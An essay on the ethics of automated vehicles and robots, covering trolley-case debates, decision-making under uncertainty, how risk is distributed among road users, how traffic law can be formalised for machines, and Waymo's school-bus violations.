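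Driving in carries a penalty of 50 if a wheelchair user is coming, as before, and none if the gap is empty, so its expected penalty is 23.5. Committing to the full wait carries a penalty of 18. The robot could also pause for one second, at a penalty of 1, and look again. If the camera reports movement again, which has a probability of 0.43, the robot's belief that a wheelchair user is coming rises to 0.88 and it waits, at a penalty of 18. If the camera reports no movement, the belief falls to 0.16 and the robot drives in, at an expected penalty of 8.2. Looking again therefore has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.43 × 18 + 0.57 × 8.2, or 13.4, which is the lowest of the three, provided that the camera's errors on the two looks are independent.

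Robots routinely have to choose whether to gather more information before acting, a choice that trolley cases leave out because the bystander already knows everything. Goodall describes a Google patent in which a self-driving car has stopped behind a truck and can't see the traffic light. The car can move into the next lane for a better view, and its software weighs the information it would gain against the small risk of a crash on the way.

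### "Right" comes before learning

The designer set the costs of 50, 18 and 1. Roff's main argument concerns a machine that has to learn what to do through reinforcement learning. Such a machine tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. It has to make a great many mistakes to learn. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a drone crash over 11,500 times while it learned to fly around obstacles.

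To teach a car the switch case this way, engineers would have to simulate it hundreds or thousands of times and score every ending. If they subtract 1 point for each death, staying on course scores −5 and swerving −1, so the car learns to swerve. If they subtract another 10 for any death that the car causes by swerving, swerving scores −11 and the car learns to stay on course. In both cases the car learns the moral judgement that the engineers put into the scores. As Roff says, "the math cannot help" unless one already knows the right answer.

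She concludes that researchers must decide whether they want to model moral dilemmas or solve them. Surveys can model dilemmas by recording what people think, but people may be wrong about what they ought to do. She adds that survey answers are unreliable because psychologists and economists have shown that people choose inconsistently between gambles. This argument is weaker, because someone can be inconsistent about gambles and still hold a firm, consistent view that a car should never mount the pavement.

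### Whether the argument survives learned driving

Roff calls the POMDP the most likely of several models for a self-driving car and presents reinforcement learning as one of several ways to find a policy. Parts of her argument depend on these choices. The delivery robot at the netting, for example, needed no training episodes, because a planner with written scores can calculate its best action directly. Roff acknowledges that exact calculation becomes impossible for large problems. Engineers then approximate, and the resulting policy may not be the best one even by its own scores.

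End-to-end driving systems fit her description even less well. A single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking, and it may learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. Nobody can read off its belief about a pedestrian, and it may have no written reward.

Her conclusion mostly still holds. Whatever software is driving, a car on a street faces uncertainty and a succession of choices. It also still needs a standard of what is "right", which in imitation learning comes from the recordings. If the recorded drivers passed cyclists closely, so will the car. Whoever selects the recordings is specifying what counts as good driving, but less openly than an engineer who writes down a penalty, because the software contains no explicit value for a cyclist's safety.

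Basl and Behrends build their case on an imagined disagreement between two programmers on one team about a car's training data. One wants to leave out unavoidable crashes because they hardly ever happen. The other wants half the data to show them because it is so important to get them right. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and even get it into more crashes.

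In an invented example, two fleets of cars drive the same distance. The first, trained only on ordinary driving, gets into two unavoidable dilemmas, kills five people in each, and kills 40 people in other crashes, for a total of 50 deaths. The second, trained heavily on dilemmas, gets into four, kills one person in each, and kills 55 people in other crashes, for a total of 59. A programmer who learned from the switch case to save as many lives as possible should apply that lesson to the fleet as a whole and choose the first one, even though its cars do the opposite of what a bystander at the switch would do, hitting five people and sparing one.

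A self-driving car that nobody trained for dilemmas will still act in some way when it faces one. If it kills someone, its maker can truthfully tell the family that the company never chose this victim over another. But the company did choose the training data, and it should be able to explain that choice.

### What the defenders get right

The philosopher Patrick Lin defends trolley cases as "intuition pumps", ways to draw out what people believe about a principle. He argues that a crash dilemma isolates the questions of whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to think about both, so they bear more responsibility for a bad result. Goodall, though a critic of trolley cases, gives an example of how they can be useful. If a car that always minimises total harm has to hit one of two motorcyclists, it will always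 hit the one wearing a helmet. Many people would find that unfair, and it is better to learn this from a thought experiment than from a real crash.

Keeling offers the fullest defence of trolley cases. He uses an analogy from physics to answer the complaint that such cases never happen. The ideal gas law describes gases whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but engineers can still learn a lot about real gases from the law. He argues that an idealised case can likewise show that some feature of an act matters morally, and that the feature still matters in messier situations.

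Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks braking is plainly permissible. If so, avoiding harm can't be all that matters. He is objecting to *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, which calls such dilemmas too contrived to inform engineering or policy. But in the passage he quotes, they say only that avoiding harm is a driver's *main* safety goal, and his example doesn't refute that.

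On uncertainty, Keeling points out that an expected score weights each outcome's value by its probability, so somebody has to settle the values first. Trolley cases are a way to work on those values. He and Roff agree more here than they appear to. She says that "right" must be specified before a machine can learn it, and he describes how philosophers might specify it.

A value found in cases where the outcome is certain may not hold for small risks. The US Department of Transportation recommended spending up to $9.4 million on safety improvements to prevent one statistical death. Goodall points out that this doesn't mean someone can pay $9.4 million and then legally kill a person, and that nobody consults the figure before rescuing trapped miners. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Keeling could reply that his "outcomes" can include the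 fact that someone was exposed to a risk. But a case without risk can't show how much weight that fact deserves.

Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a crash as input and return the permitted manoeuvres. Keeling agrees that a car won't have enough information about who is involved, or how likely each person is to survive, to run them. He gives up this use of trolley cases entirely and wants them to inform the car's designers instead. Basl and Behrends give the cases the same role.

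Nyholm, who helped start the criticism in a 2016 paper with Jilles Smids, now thinks the comparison is bound to be useful, either directly, because trolley cases raise issues that matter for cars, or indirectly, because listing the differences makes clear what does matter. The table of assumptions shows that the indirect benefit is real, but criticising almost any bad analogy would provide the same benefit.

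### Whom people blame

In 2015 Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues reported that the public judges humans and robots differently in trolley cases. People blamed a human more for sacrificing one person to save four than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Trolley judgements about people therefore can't be assumed to apply to robots.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle, Scheutz, the designer Jodi Forlizzi and the psychologist John Voiklis, reports three online experiments from 2016 that tested this further. Participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners on board. In the first two experiments, a repairman, a "state-of-the-art repair robot" or an artificial intelligence could divert the train onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner. In the third, the agent could open a chute and drop a heavy cart onto the tracks, which would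 slow the train and save the four but kill one person. Some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical-looking robot and others saw a humanoid one, with the same text. They rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible.

| Experiment | Agent | Blame for intervening | Blame for not intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (633 people), with drawings | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| 1, with drawings | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
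| 3 (423 people), text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| 3, text only | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 3, with drawings | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| 3, with drawings | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The figures for the first experiment come from participants who read neutral wording, in which the agent decides whether to "switch" the train. Participants who read that the agent might "direct the train toward the single miner" judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, so the difference found with the neutral wording disappeared.

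The second experiment, with 941 people, failed to replicate the first. Participants blamed both the human and the robot more for intervening, by 18.1 and 13.4 points respectively. The third experiment reproduced the first's pattern, but only weakly. For the drawings, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 0.08. For the text-only version, the paper reports 0.031, which matches a one-tailed test (one that counts only differences in the predicted direction). The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.06. In the first experiment, the direct comparison of mechanical and humanoid robots also fell short of significance, at 0.11. Between 23% and 36% of participants in the three experiments refused to blame a machine at all.

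The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that people hold robots to a different standard in trolley dilemmas. The effect of wording and drawings matters more to anyone who would use surveys to decide how to program cars. If a phrase about the victim can change how people judge a robot, the survey's designer has some influence over the results.

### Ordinary driving

Johannes Himmelreich, in a 2018 paper subtitled "The Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles in Mundane Situations", doubts that a car could ever face a real trolley case. If it is going slowly enough to choose between victims, it can usually stop, and if it is going too fast to stop, it probably lacks the control to choose. The argument is stronger for a delivery robot, which stops in 0.75 metres when travelling at 1.5 metres a second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. Keeling gives a counterexample in which a bus swerves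 into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge and the car can hit either the bus or the side of the bridge, but this requires higher speeds than the robot's.

Real crashes have raised other questions. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* notes that trolley-like collisions never turn up in the news or in judicial decisions, while about 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016. Nyholm recounts three early crashes of automated cars, and a ranking of victims would not have helped with any of them. A Google car hit a bus in 2016. Later that year a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the man in the car. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Google promised better predictions of what buses do, Tesla promised better sensors,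 and Uber suspended its tests in Tempe.

Himmelreich focuses on the moral content of everyday manoeuvres, such as how hard to brake before a crossing when a pedestrian might step out. Even *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, by researchers who run dilemma surveys, concedes that trolley-style cases exaggerate the decisions cars will face. It proposes studying how aggressively a car should move in heavy traffic or how fast it should go with a seriously ill passenger. Himmelreich also regards the problem as political, because people will go on disagreeing about moral principles and a society needs a compromise that most of them can accept. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but argues that it is not enough, since a majority can accept something immoral.

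In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) turn everyday driving into something engineers can test. An examiner who passes a human driver presumes that the driver has enough common sense for situations outside the test, but the researchers don't presume this of cars. They want cars' behaviour to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*. By this standard, the delivery robot in the middle of the pavement would be safe but not reasonable. The criteria can conflict, however, and listing them doesn't settle how much comfort to give up for a little more safety.

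Goodall proposes risk management, which multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. The Google patent for the car behind the truck gives an example with illustrative figures. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so it adds a penalty of 1. Losing the camera's present view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so it also adds 1. Because the magnitudes are explicit, anyone can see that the one for hitting a pedestrian is only 10,000 times the one for losing a camera view, and can object that this is too low. Investigators can also trace a crash back through the numbers, which they can't do with an opaque learned policy.

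A low total risk can still be divided unfairly. In another patent that Goodall discusses, a car in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, and nobody would have asked either group. If poorer people drive the smaller cars, the software shifts risk onto them, although no one intended it.

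### Where to drive when passing a cyclist

In an invented example, self-driving cars on a narrow road can overtake cyclists in one of two positions. Position A keeps the car well away from oncoming traffic but close to the cyclist, and position B gives the cyclist more room but puts the car nearer to oncoming traffic. The table gives the expected number of serious injuries per million passes.

| Position | Cyclist | Passenger | Sum | Greatest individual risk |
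|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

A company that minimises the sum of the risks picks A, while one that minimises the greatest risk to any individual picks B. The second rule resembles the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal that a car facing a crash should choose the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. Keeling's objection that the car doesn't know enough is much weaker here, because engineers can work out the averages in advance from records of many passes.

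Small differences could change the result. If the cyclist's figure for A were 2.2 instead of 2.0, the two sums would be equal. They would also be equal if an injury to a cyclist counted for 1.2 times as much as an injury to a passenger, and any heavier weighting would favour B. One argument for the extra weight is that the passenger gets a ride in return for the risk, while the cyclist gets nothing. The distinction between killing and letting die, which trolley cases illustrate well, doesn't help here because the car creates both risks.

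The risk per pass also differs from the risk per person. Suppose that the cars overtake one commuting cyclist 1,000 times a year, while a regular passenger's car overtakes 100 cyclists a year. Under A, the cyclist has a 1 in 500 chance of serious injury each year and the passenger has a 1 in 50,000 chance. Under B, the cyclist's chance is 1 in 1,000 and the passenger's is about 1 in 7,100. The cyclist is worse off than the passenger under both A and B, which strengthens the case for B under the second rule.

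Hardly anyone at a public meeting would want to debate sums and maximums. If the cars make 50 million such passes a year, an official could put the choice like this:

> The cars can pass close to cyclists, or further out and nearer to oncoming traffic. If they pass close, we expect about 110 people to be seriously injured each year, 100 of them cyclists and 10 passengers. If they pass further out, we expect about 120, of whom 50 would be cyclists and 70 passengers. Which should they do?

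People can answer this without knowing what a cost function is. One resident may say that all injuries count equally, so 110 is better than 120. A cyclist may reply that she never agreed to face more danger to make someone else's ride safer. The official should leave phrases like "danger they never agreed to" to the residents, because wording can influence people's judgement, as it did for the miners.

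A resident will probably ask why the cars have to overtake there at all, or why they can't slow down first. The philosopher Allen Wood makes the same complaint about trolley cases. He thinks the real moral issue is usually how anyone allowed the situation to arise, and that safer trolleys and better signs would prevent most of these situations. Trolley cases exclude that question, but a town can act on it by lowering the speed limit or building a cycle lane. Another resident may want to know what the law already requires of a driver who overtakes a cyclist. The engineer Chris Gerdes also looks to the law for an answer to crash dilemmas, and Germany has adopted rules on them.

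## Writing legal duties so that machines can follow them and people can check

Gerdes worked with engineers at Ford to determine whether the company's policy of always following the law applies to automated driving, and when, if ever, a car may ethically break a traffic law (Stanford HAI, *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, 2023). *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which Gerdes co-wrote, argues that American law already contains the answer if engineers read beyond the traffic code.

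### What a driver already owes

Each American state writes its own traffic code, but all borrow from a model text, the Uniform Vehicle Code. It requires drivers to stay in one lane as nearly as practicable, to follow other vehicles no more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", and to drive at a reasonable speed. A duty of care underlies these rules, which is the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm anyone else on the road. Under California's jury instructions, this duty requires drivers to look out for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles, and to swerve as well as brake if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

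Courts have also decided when a driver may break a rule. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court held that a driver may leave the lane when it is prudent to do so, such as to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. The necessity defence goes further. In Florida, a driver can plead it if she reasonably believed that someone faced real and imminent harm, did not intentionally cause the danger, had no reasonable alternative to breaking the law, and avoided more harm than she caused. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a Californian judge wrote that nobody has to bleed to death to obey the Vehicle Code.

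D'Amato and colleagues turn this material into three principles, in order of priority.

1. The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It may set aside a traffic rule if this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would do, and obeying would cause greater harm.
3. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, it chooses manoeuvres that keep traffic moving without unreasonable risk.

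They test the principles on the case of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, which it may not normally cross. A pedestrian steps out so close that braking alone won't prevent a collision. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, goes around the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If another car is coming the other way, the first car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, although it will hit the pedestrian. Gerdes applies the same reasoning to a bicycle that suddenly enters the car's lane. He argues that drivers who follow the rules can expect that nobody will involve them in someone else's collision.

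To turn this into software requirements, the paper defines three boundaries around the car. The outermost protects the passengers' comfort. The middle one, the duty-of-care envelope, is the smallest distance from another road user that still counts as reasonable care, given the speed, the road surface and what the car can physically do. The innermost, the collision envelope, is the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error. The planning software predicts about ten seconds ahead. If it predicts that someone will enter the duty-of-care envelope, the car must restore the distance while still obeying the traffic code. The car may cross the line only if the software predicts a breach of the collision envelope.

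The principles take a defensible side in the trolley debate, but the paper is too quick to say that they leave "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". They treat every collision as equally harmful, so a car may not scrape an oncoming lorry at walking pace to avoid killing a pedestrian. The principles also give little guidance on risks short of an imminent collision. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) asks whether an automated vehicle should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect other road users from an equal or greater one. The two positions for passing a cyclist raise that question, and a car could meet its duty of care in either.

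Somebody also has to decide how large the duty-of-care envelope is. An envelope that is too small lets the car frighten or endanger people, while one that is too large rules out gaps the car could use to escape. Gerdes (2023), in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, argues that society has already settled how safe is safe enough. He grants that engineers must still translate "reasonable" into their own terms, and that each developer has some freedom in how to do so. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, are less confident that the question is settled. They note that researchers have tried to define good driving for over a century and that no framework yet ties their principles together.

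### From statute to formula

A lawyer can check a translation only if she can read what comes out of each step. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules like this:

1. Choose a rule and collect whatever interprets it, such as treaties, court decisions and legal commentaries.
2. Restate it in ordinary language, with its exceptions, precisely enough to settle when it applies. Lawyers check this version.
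3. Define each term as a condition that the car can measure.
4. Combine the conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "always" and "until", that a computer can check.

Their first rule concerns safe distance. As *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on keeping a language model's driving decisions safe, renders the German regulation, a driver must generally stay far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. The measurable version compares two stopping distances:

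required gap = vt + v²/2b − u²/2c

Here v is the car's own speed, t its reaction time and b its strongest braking, while u and c are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the vehicle ahead at 20. Both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the car reacts in 0.3 seconds. The car travels 9 metres before it starts to brake and another 56.25 while braking. The vehicle ahead takes 25 metres to stop. The required gap is 9 + 56.25 − 25, or 40.25 metres.

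| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.25 m |
| The car reacts in 1 second | 61.25 m |
| The vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.25 m |
| Both vehicles are doing 30 m/s | 9 m |

The last row is physically correct, but most drivers would say a car 9 metres behind them at 108 km/h was tailgating. Maierhofer and colleagues add a little caution by assuming that the vehicle ahead can brake slightly harder than the car behind, at 10.5 rather than 10 metres per second squared. With their values, the gap at equal speeds is about 11 metres.

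The finished rule is: always, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last 3 seconds, the gap is larger than the required gap. "Always" and "during the last 3 seconds" are operators of the logic, and everything else is a condition with its own definition. "Ahead", for instance, means the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the lane than the car's front bumper.

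The rule allows 3 seconds because another driver can put the car in breach. Suppose a driver doing 20 metres a second pulls in 30 metres in front of the car in the example. The car needs 40.25 metres and has only 30, although it has done nothing wrong. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared after its 0.3-second reaction, it complies again about two seconds after the cut-in, when it is 16 metres behind and has slowed to 23 metres a second. A separate rule against abrupt braking makes an exception for a car that has lost its safe distance, because otherwise the car would have to break one rule to satisfy the other.

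Those two seconds are still dangerous despite the exception. If the newcomer braked to a halt at once, the car would need 65 metres to stop and have only 55. The exception assigns responsibility for that danger to the driver who cut in. Because of the exception, a program that checks the formula against a recording can find both when the gap was too short and whether a cut-in excused it. A worried passenger could then get a truthful answer, that the car was too close for two seconds because somebody pulled in front of it.

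*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, does the same for German junctions, with and without traffic lights.

### Deciding which rule gives way

A car that has to cross a line to avoid a pedestrian can't satisfy every rule, so the rules need to be ranked. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy.

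A rule in a rulebook is a score for how badly a course of events violates it, with zero for full compliance. If the score for breaking a 45 km/h limit were always 1, slowing down would not lower the score of a car that was already speeding. The paper suggests multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. Four seconds above the limit with a top speed of 50 km/h then scores 20, and two seconds with a top speed of 60 km/h scores 30.

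The rulebook compares whole outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other does, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

| Path | Stays blocked | Crosses the line | Comes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the vehicle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Swing out over the line | No | Yes | No |

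If the rule against staying blocked ranks highest and the rules on clearance and lane-keeping are not ranked against each other, both ways of passing are better than staying put, but neither is better than the other. Ranking clearance above lane-keeping makes the car swing out of its lane, and the reverse makes it squeeze past within it. The same choice arises when the obstacle is a slow cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues would reject both manoeuvres if squeezing past breached the duty of care and the code forbade crossing the line. Their car would wait behind the cyclist, because no collision is imminent.

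Censi and colleagues also rank collisions by fault. In one experiment, they made a car's planning software respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car, travelling at 9.5 metres a second, could not stop in time. When all collisions ranked equally, the software chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, the software kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Gerdes's principles give the same result. People might still want to know whether a company adopted such a ranking to respect others' rights or to limit its own liability, since the software's behaviour would not show which.

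nuTonomy's cars ran on about 15 rules. The paper estimates that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. Human safety comes first, and the paper regards the order of everything below it as open to discussion. It wants national or global regulation, after public debate, to fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, so that engineers don't have to.

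### Vague words and rules that people bend

Maierhofer and colleagues think that traffic law is vague because courts must often decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records the scene, so they think its rules can be exact. But a word like "reasonable" also covers situations that nobody foresaw. The Texas court mentioned a fallen branch and a stray cyclist, and a formula that listed only those two would forbid a car to steer round a mattress. D'Amato and colleagues assume that the ruling extends to pedestrians and other fallen objects. They are probably right, but that is a lawyer's inference, and the formula would cover those cases only if someone added them.

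Appeal decisions don't always loosen a rule. A Florida court held that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was reason enough for the police to stop a driver. Few traffic violations reach an appeal court, and each ruling binds only its own state, so engineers will find no ruling on many points. Where there is no ruling, the legal scholar Henry Prakken has proposed that industry standards could help define what is reasonable.

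With exact rules, we can also measure how often people break them. Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from German motorways. Of these vehicles, 62.9% kept the safe distance, 77.9% obeyed the speed limits, and 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. The distance rule was lenient because it assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which few human drivers could match.

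Some companies respond by teaching cars to drive "naturalistically", so that they speed when everyone else does. Gerdes objects that this has no legal basis. D'Amato and colleagues add that if cars obey traffic law strictly, legislators can change how whole fleets behave by changing the law, which has never worked as well with human drivers. They admit that strict obedience may slow cars down, and they want developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with regulators. Strict obedience also makes a car's behaviour easier to explain, because developers can cite the speed limit as the reason for its speed instead of having only the fact that others were speeding too.

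### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate German and international traffic rules into temporal logic. Two studies from 2026 report how often models get such formulas wrong.

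Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. The model got 60% right with plain text and 19 worked examples, and 55% when the rules were in a stricter, more regular English. It did best, at 75%, with a longer prompt that had it identify who must do what and when, describe the scene on the road, and only then write the code and explain it.

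The test used only twenty rules, so the gap between 75% and 60% is three rules. The true rate behind the 75% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Even if the true rate is 75%, a rulebook of 15 rules would have only about a 1% chance of containing no errors, assuming errors are independent.

A wrong translation can also look right. One of the rules says that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane to overtake. The correct code includes a condition on how the driver overtakes. If the model omitted it, the code would still run but would ban all overtaking, even of a cyclist whom the driver could safely pass within the lane. The worked example for this rule lists its exceptions as "none". The sentence itself contains no exceptions, but other parts of the law provide defences such as necessity, which a system that translates one sentence at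 a time will miss.

A car also has to identify which rules apply where it is. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to select the tags that fit each provision from a set of 227 covering road features and situations.

| Method | Correct tags that it found | Chosen tags that were correct |
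|---|---|---|
| Model without help | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 39.0% | 87.3% |
| The researchers' method, with a learned prompt for each tag | 95.3% | 76.3% |

Without help, the model often mistagged provisions that mentioned traffic lights as being about junctions or crossings. After fine-tuning, it assigned so few tags that it missed most of the correct ones. Even with the best method, about a quarter of the chosen tags were wrong. A missed provision could lead to a violation, and an irrelevant one could make the car stop unnecessarily.

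Jian and colleagues then had models write what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features, and scored the results by similarity to requirements written by hand. Similarity is a weak test of legal accuracy, because a requirement missing the word "not" still shares nearly all its words with the correct one. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and Qwen3-8B is small, so newer models may make fewer mistakes. At the error rates measured so far, the models' output is a draft that a lawyer has to check line by line.

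### Britain, Germany and California

Legislators must decide how much of this translation to do themselves. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most of it to ministers, who must write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Judging by the German recordings, careful and competent drivers are much better than typical ones. The Act counts a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This is less strict than a formula beginning with "always", but somebody has to decide how low is acceptable.

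Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a car that drives without a human driver to have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one interest or another is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. These rules therefore favour hitting an empty parked car over hitting a pedestrian. Gerdes's principles don't clearly do so, because they count all collisions alike. The Act does not specify whether a car may endanger one person to save several.

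The Act also covers cases where a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example when a van is parked beside a solid line. The car must enter a safe state, normally by stopping, and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who approves or rejects it. If the local code lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would let the car itself determine whether a double-parked vehicle counts as one.

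California has concentrated on enforcement. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the agency that grants its permits. The notice describes what the officer saw. To give a useful answer, the company needs a log showing which rule the car was applying and how it interpreted the situation.

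### Stopped school buses

The rule on school buses is among the most exact in traffic law. In Texas, a driver approaching a stopped school bus from either direction while its red lights are flashing must stop and may not go on until the bus moves, the bus driver waves the car on or the lights go off. Oncoming traffic is exempt if a physical barrier or strip of land separates the two directions. The rule translates easily into temporal logic: it is always the case that, if the bus has stopped with its lights flashing and no such barrier separates it from the car, the car stops and stays stopped *until* one of those three things happens.

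Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, then counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five of them happened after Waymo told the district it had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry in January 2026.

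Vague wording can't explain these violations. In some cases the cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on, so they followed the first half of the rule but broke the "until" condition. A program checking the formula against the car's log would have caught this even without a collision, provided the log correctly showed the lights flashing.

The Atlanta case shows why that proviso matters. The car was leaving a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign from there. If the log recorded the lights as off, the car would count as having obeyed the law under the formula. Engineers could write a stricter condition that treats the lights as on until the car detects that they are off. Cars would then wait behind some buses for no reason, but that seems a minor drawback where children may be crossing. The cameras in Austin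 provided a second check because they recorded the lights independently of the car.

### When a person may hit the robot

Traffic codes contain little about how closely a robot may follow someone on foot. Self-defence law limits this indirectly by defining what that person may do in response. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) reduces the American law to two conditions. The person must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be proportionate to the threat.

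The belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. Courts take into account what the person knew and had been through, and most people know very little about what a pavement robot can do. Force is also more easily proportionate against a robot than against a human attacker, because a robot is property and has no right to defend itself. A frightened person may therefore be justified in destroying it even when the threat to her is fairly minor.

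Zhu and colleagues imagine someone walking home alone at night. A robot follows quietly, keeping a constant distance that is considerate by its own standards, then speeds up to pass. It has followed every rule about personal space, but its behaviour resembles a stalker's. In another of their cases, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down. Its designers intended this as a safe response, but it alarms the person even more. Between people, a step back can show that a fight is over, but no robot has a gesture that strangers understand so well. The US Supreme Court once held that a man who had kicked another regained his right to self-defence by stepping back.

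These cases are hypothetical, and the first is weaker than the paper suggests. A robot that keeps its distance doesn't threaten imminent harm, so the walker would have little defence if she smashed it before it sped up. The law also varies by state, and some require people to retreat first if they can. But if a company waited for a court to settle the matter, it would be relying on frightened strangers to know the law.

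The company could instead write its own rule: whenever the robot is within 10 metres behind a lone pedestrian after dark, it must within 20 seconds drop back, cross the road, or pass with its lights on and an audible warning. A computer can check that as easily as the safe-distance rule. But no statute or court decision sets the 10 metres or the 20 seconds, so the company would have to ask people who walk home at night what those limits should be.

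## Turning social expectations into rules and finding their conflicts

Asking people where such limits should lie is an early step in writing SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Every SLEEC rule has the form "*when* something happens, *then* the robot responds, *unless* some condition holds". The company's rule about lone pedestrians after dark already has a "when" and a "then", and could gain an exception for someone who has asked the robot to follow. Lawyers and nurses can read such rules more easily than the formulas used for traffic law.

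Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out the whole process. Their example is a care robot that helps someone with mild physical and cognitive impairments to cook at home, and calls for help after a fall. The work goes like this:

1. List what the robot can sense and do.
2. Gather principles from the people affected, from experts, and from laws and professional codes.
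3. Find something measurable to stand in for each principle.
4. Write the rules.
5. Check them for conflicts and other faults.
6. Build them into the robot.
7. Verify that its design obeys them.

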